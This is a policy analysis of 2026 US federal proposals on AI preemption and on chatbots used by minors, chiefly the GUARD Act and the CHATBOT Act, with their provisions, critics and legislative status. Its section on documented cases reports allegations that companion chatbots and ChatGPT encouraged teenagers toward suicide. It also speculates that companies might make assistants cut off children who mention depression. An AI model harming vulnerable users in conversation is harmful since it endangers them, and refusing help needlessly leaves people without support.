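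Blackburn's draft would override state laws that conflict with it. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* that the draft's child-safety rules would set a minimum standard, while the White House's would set a maximum. Mitchell also wrote that Blackburn placed responsibility on the chatbot's developer, while the White House placed it on parents. This difference matters for companion chatbots because parents cannot supervise every conversation, even though they can refuse a download.

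Schweppe thought Blackburn was not really trying to pass her own framework but to get parts of it into the White House's bill. Blackburn did tell Mitchell that she expected "additions and subtractions", but she also said her draft was the one that would go forward in committee, and she insisted on the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act and the GUARD Act. Her draft's ban on companion chatbots for minors comes from the GUARD Act, whereas the app store bill on Schweppe's list would let a child download such a chatbot with a parent's consent.

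In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackburn listed supporters from the music and film industries, child-safety campaigners and the conservative activist Mike Davis, but did not name APP. The Institute for Family Studies warmly welcomed her draft in *Four ‘C’heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, even though she intended it to replace the patchwork of state laws. The institute was therefore also willing to give up some state laws, if it got more in return than Schweppe had asked for.

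### The House package and the end of 2026

By June the White House was openly offering to support federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act and a law against unauthorised digital replicas if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Free-speech groups objected. The offer was close to the bargain Schweppe had described in March, though nothing shows that he brought it about.

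The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft published that month, took a more limited approach. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation that it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for only three years. States could still regulate how companies offer AI products and how people use them. The chatbot law in the example would probably still be allowed, because it concerns a product already on the market.

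Child safety legislation moved separately. In March, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 28 votes to 24, with no Democratic support (The Washington Times, 2026). Twenty Texas state senators from both parties complained that the bill lacked a duty of care and would override conflicting state laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Texas Lawmakers Demand GOP Fight for Stronger Child Protections Against AI*). The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat then agreed on a new text (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). The House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, just over the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure.

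The new text addressed one of the Texans' complaints. It still overrides conflicting state laws, but the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes it as a federal floor because it expressly preserves state laws that give minors "greater protection". Both rules in the example should therefore survive. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the Act.

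APP got part of what it wanted. The package contains the SCREEN Act and a chatbot measure, the SAFE BOTS Act, which applies when a company knew or should have known that a user was a minor. But as Thayer pointed out, the package requires age checks only for sexually explicit material, so it does not include the app store mandate. The House also did not demand broad preemption in exchange, though it may only have postponed that demand. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, wrote that House leaders had expected White House support, "possibly in exchange for future support of preemptive AI legislation".

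The package met resistance in the Senate, where sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act objected that the House had removed the duty of care and required only "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures". A company could meet that requirement by writing and enforcing a policy on self-harm, while the Senate version would also hold it responsible for a design that encouraged self-harm. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that key senators gave the package little chance as it stood.

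In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month, and that states went ahead on their own.

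APP is not known to have commented publicly on preemption after June. In August, Schilling published an article in The Federalist headlined "Smut Industry Terrified Of Bill To Keep Kids From Their Sick Products", which suggests that pornography was still the group's priority in Congress.

In early December, after Democratic gains in the midterm elections, there was still no national standard. Schweppe had hoped that a Republican Congress would pass one in 2026. Any bill not enacted before that Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought the new Congress might pass a national standard.

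## Two bills on chatbots and minors, and the objections to them

In his terms for a national standard, Schweppe asked only for "some level" of protection for children using chatbots. By the end of April 2026, APP had endorsed two bills that proposed specific protections. The GUARD Act, led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would bar minors from companion chatbots. The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz introduced with Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would leave the decision to parents.

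### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, as Hawley introduced it in October 2025, would have made people prove their age before using almost any AI chatbot. The Senate Judiciary Committee's narrower version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), requires age checks only for companion chatbots.

Under that version, a chatbot is an "AI companion" if it simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also meets one of two tests. The first is that it persistently expresses affection or discusses the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity". A Character.AI character clearly qualifies. ChatGPT is a harder case because it is a general assistant, but it might meet the definition if a teenager confides in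 it every night.

Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect, until its user proved to be an adult. New users would face the same check, and companies would have to repeat it periodically. A typed birth date would not be enough, but a company could accept an ID, or age information that a bank, app store or operating system had taken from an ID. An app store that had checked IDs under the App Store Accountability Act, APP's other priority, could therefore supply the proof of age.

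General chatbots, too, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and they could not pose as licensed professionals. A company would commit a crime if it offered a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the chatbot engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or induced them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. The maximum fine would be $250,000 per offence, with the same maximum for civil penalties for breaking the age-check and disclosure rules.

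Only the US attorney general could seek those civil penalties. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation but could not collect money. Parents would get no right to sue, although Thayer had listed that right among the GUARD Act's contributions to a national package. The bill would set a federal minimum, so state laws "at least as protective" would stay in force, including the chatbot law in the earlier example.

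### The CHATBOT Act

Cruz's bill covers websites and apps whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot, whether a companion or a general assistant. It leaves out educational products and most business tools. It may also leave out a companion chatbot inside a social network, because the network's main function is something else, whereas the GUARD Act would cover that chatbot.

As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026) would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account. Parents could limit chatbot time, turn off rewards and notifications, decide how much the chatbot remembers, and read every conversation. Every setting would default to its most protective option.

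For users aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent. The family account would be optional, but without one the main settings would stay locked at their strictest levels. Companies could not use any minor's personal data to target advertising.

These duties apply only if a company "knows" the user's age, which includes what a reasonable person would have realised from the circumstances. The bill explicitly does not require companies to verify ages or collect new age data.

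The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the Act. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* puts the penalties at more than $50,000 per violation. State attorneys general would have more power than under the GUARD Act, since they could sue for compensation when a company broke the rules on accounts and consent. Parents could not sue under this bill either.

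The CHATBOT Act would override only state laws that conflict with it, and it lets states give "greater protection to children". But the bill defines a child as someone under 13, so that clause would not explicitly protect a state law barring 15-year-olds from companion chatbots. A company could argue that Congress had left the choice to parents. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a small amendment would fix it.

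The Senate Commerce Committee later strengthened the bill to require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from sharing obscene content with minors or materially assisting suicide, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

### A 15-year-old opens a companion app

Suppose a 15-year-old girl downloads an app that offers a simulated boyfriend. Under the GUARD Act, the company must ask her to prove she is an adult. She can't, so the company must refuse her, even if her parents would have agreed. She might still get in by using her mother's ID or bank details. If the company skipped the check, it would risk a civil penalty of up to $250,000.

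Under the CHATBOT Act, the result depends on what the company knows about a user's age. If a girl enters her real birth date, the company must contact a parent, and she gets an account only if the parent consents. The parent can then open a family account and read her conversations, or leave her with the locked settings. Either way, she can still talk to a simulated boyfriend.

If a teenager enters a false birth date and nothing else reveals her age, the company has no duty to contact anyone. She might later mention her tenth-grade homework, which could be enough for the company to "know" her age. But the consent rule for teenagers applies before she creates an account, and the introduced text does not clearly require the company to close an existing one.

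If both bills became law, the GUARD Act's ban would decide this case, and the CHATBOT Act would matter mainly for general assistants.

### Why APP backed both

In the American Principles Project (APP) release on the GUARD Act, Schilling cited explicit content and "manipulative conversations" and said child safety should prevail over the "unchecked interests of Silicon Valley". He also said the bill "gives parents peace of mind". In the same release, APP promoted the SCREEN and App Store Accountability Acts and urged the Senate to pass "age verification legislation without delay", so it was presenting the chatbot bill as part of its older campaign.

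The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* includes an endorsement from Schweppe. He referred to "horrific chatbot stories" and to meetings with victims and their families, and said the bill would "better allow parents to direct their kids’ online experience". He called Cruz a longtime champion on the issue and did not mention Cruz's leading role in the moratorium.

Neither statement explains why parents should control a child's use of companion chatbots under one bill and have no say under the other. The Bull Moose Project, another conservative group, praised the CHATBOT Act for protecting children "without banning the technology outright", which is a reason to prefer it to the GUARD Act. APP could reasonably answer that the bills complement each other, since one would ban the riskiest products and the other would give parents control over the rest, but it is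 not known to have made that argument publicly. Its endorsements also fit its advice to state legislators on pornography, which was to accept a weak law when a stronger one might fail. In this case, accepting the weaker bill meant giving up age verification, which APP had made a condition of its support for the White House framework.

Cruz's sponsorship shows that a leading advocate of the moratorium would accept federal duties on AI companies, and even some stricter state laws, where children were concerned. He could want Congress to regulate chatbots and still want to stop the states from regulating AI, so his sponsorship is not evidence that he had changed his mind about state AI laws. APP could therefore work with him without settling the wider argument over preemption.

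The bill's support from the free-market side of the party is less clear than one list suggests. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* lists the Abundance Institute, a free-market technology group, as a supporter. But the group is missing from the list in *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, and from the list issued after the committee vote. Its statement in the collection of endorsements is about a different bill, the JAWBONE Act, which concerns government pressure over online speech. The America First Policy Institute, which had welcomed Trump's December order, is on all three lists and is a better example of a preemption ally that supports the bill. The American Federation of Teachers, a labour union, is also on all three.

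### Documented cases and the scale of harm

The best-known case is Sewell Setzer III, the Florida 14-year-old whose death helped start the public alarm. He had talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

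Garcia also testified to senators. At the same hearing, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*, the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son into suicide. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the GUARD Act's ban on companions might not cover it. The bill's criminal offence could apply, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it.

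Ambrose, a critic of both bills writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), accepts that the danger is real and thinks the recent suicides and violence "establish a clear need" for effective rules. The court cases and surviving chat logs are good evidence that chatbots have had dangerous conversations with children, but weaker evidence that those conversations caused the harm, because a child in crisis usually has other troubles.

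Surveys give a better idea of how many children are exposed. In the spring of 2025, Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group that wants minors kept off AI companions, commissioned a nationally representative survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17. It found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once, 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Concerned Women for America, a conservative group, wrote in support of the CHATBOT Act that "Over 70% of kids" use AI chatbots. The survey's similar figure includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity, so it is weak evidence of regular use, and it doesn't measure how many came to harm.

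Ambrose cites a 2025 finding that one in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental-health advice. This too can support either side, because bad advice from chatbots would affect many vulnerable teenagers, but shutting teenagers out would take away something many of them rely on.

There is less research on the effects, and some of it concerns adults. In a four-week trial in 2025, Fang and colleagues assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot conversation. Those who used the chatbot most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. The CHATBOT Act would order a federal study of how chatbots affect children's relationships and mental health, with a report due within a year of enactment. Congress would therefore be legislating before it knew how common the harm was. That is easier to justify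 for a duty not to assist suicide, which places little burden on ordinary users, than for a ban on an entire class of product.

### Free speech

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, has challenged in court state laws that require age checks on social media, arguing that they violate the First Amendment. The Reason Foundation makes a similar argument about chatbots, saying that adults who must submit an ID or a face scan can no longer speak anonymously and that some will avoid chatbots rather than comply.

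Supporters of the bills have a partial answer in the Supreme Court's *Paxton* ruling, which held that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid an age check for material that is obscene for minors. Texas therefore had to show only that its law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

That reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot that offers only friendship. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to treat violence like sexual material. The majority also doubted that a state could require parental consent before children heard protected speech, which is a problem for the CHATBOT Act. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that a 17-year-old needs no parent's permission under federal law to borrow a library book or search Google, and sees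 no reason to require permission to ask a chatbot the same question.

Supporters can reply that the bills regulate products rather than ideas. Thayer endorsed the CHATBOT Act as a guardrail for "harmful AI products". This argument is strongest for features such as rewards for daily use, which express little, and weaker for a character's words. In the Setzer case, the judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The case settled without resolving the question, and a trial judge's preliminary view would not bind other courts. The committee added a clause to the GUARD Act that would keep the rest of the bill in force if a court struck down one provision. Under current law, the bill's offence on sexual content looks much more likely to survive a challenge than its ban on companionship.

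### Privacy and abusive homes

Privacy advocates object to both bills, though the CHATBOT Act does not formally require age checks. EFF and the Reason Foundation predict that companies would demand IDs or face scans anyway, because they would be penalised for failing to recognise a minor. Companies would also need to confirm that the consenting adult was the teenager's parent. The bill's protection against mandatory age checks would help a company in court, but a cautious company might collect the data rather than rely on that protection.

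The GUARD Act explicitly requires age checks and limits what companies may do with the data. They must collect as little as possible, encrypt it in transit, and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary, and they may not sell it. These rules reduce the privacy risk but cannot remove it, especially since companies must keep repeating the checks. The committee did more for privacy when it narrowed the bill, because adults who use only general assistants would no longer have to prove their age.

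Ambrose prefers an optional "child flag". A parent would set the child's age once on a phone or computer, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. Adults would not need to prove their age. But the flag would protect only children whose parents switch it on, and children with inattentive parents may need protection most.

Parental control can also endanger a child when the parent is the threat. A teenager might tell a chatbot about abuse at home or about being gay. Under the CHATBOT Act, a parent with a family account could read the "full record", and EFF warns that these archives could be exposed in family disputes as well as to hackers. The Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm, which supports the bill, believes parents have the "fundamental responsibility" for how their children grow up. That is a fair principle for most families, but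 the bill as introduced makes no exception for children with abusive parents.

An exception for conversations about abuse would reduce this danger while keeping parental control over other conversations. Ambrose suggests another safeguard, requiring companion chatbots that act like teachers or therapists to report abuse as those professionals must. The GUARD Act avoids parental surveillance but would cut the same teenager off from companion chatbots entirely. EFF also complained that the act gave parents no way to consent and users no way to appeal a mistaken age check, and the committee's version adds neither.

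### What children might lose

ITIF objects to bans mainly because they remove benefits along with risks. Ambrose notes that companions are available at any hour, including when a lonely child has nobody else to talk to, and that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. The GUARD Act would still let minors use general assistants, which answers much of this objection. But because the definition refers to emotional disclosures, a nervous company might block minors from general assistants too, or make its assistant end the conversation when a child mentions being depressed.

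The benefits have not been measured any better than the harms. Ambrose admits that AI companions bring "new and serious risks" and says their effects are under-researched. A child may find a chatbot comforting without getting better, or may put off asking an adult for help.

ITIF does support some narrower rules. Ambrose praises the CHATBOT Act's parental controls, though ITIF opposes mandatory time limits and bans on targeted advertising. Ambrose also favours laws like California's SB 243, which requires companion services to refer suicidal users to crisis services and report each year how often they do so. Neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act as introduced contains such a requirement. The omission is notable because a referral rule responds directly to the deaths that prompted both bills and does not require anyone to prove their age.

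### Where the bills stand

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026. Bereaved parents watched the vote, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill went onto the Senate calendar on 11 May. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, sponsored a House version, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

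The Commerce Committee also unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, probably on 5 August, the day it approved the Kids Online Safety Act. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four child-safety proposals together and that several senators had called the House-passed package "toothless".

By early December 2026, neither chatbot bill had become law, and neither is known to have received a full Senate vote. The unanimous committee votes suggest that few senators want to openly oppose protections for children, but the votes did not get the bills time for a debate before the session's end.
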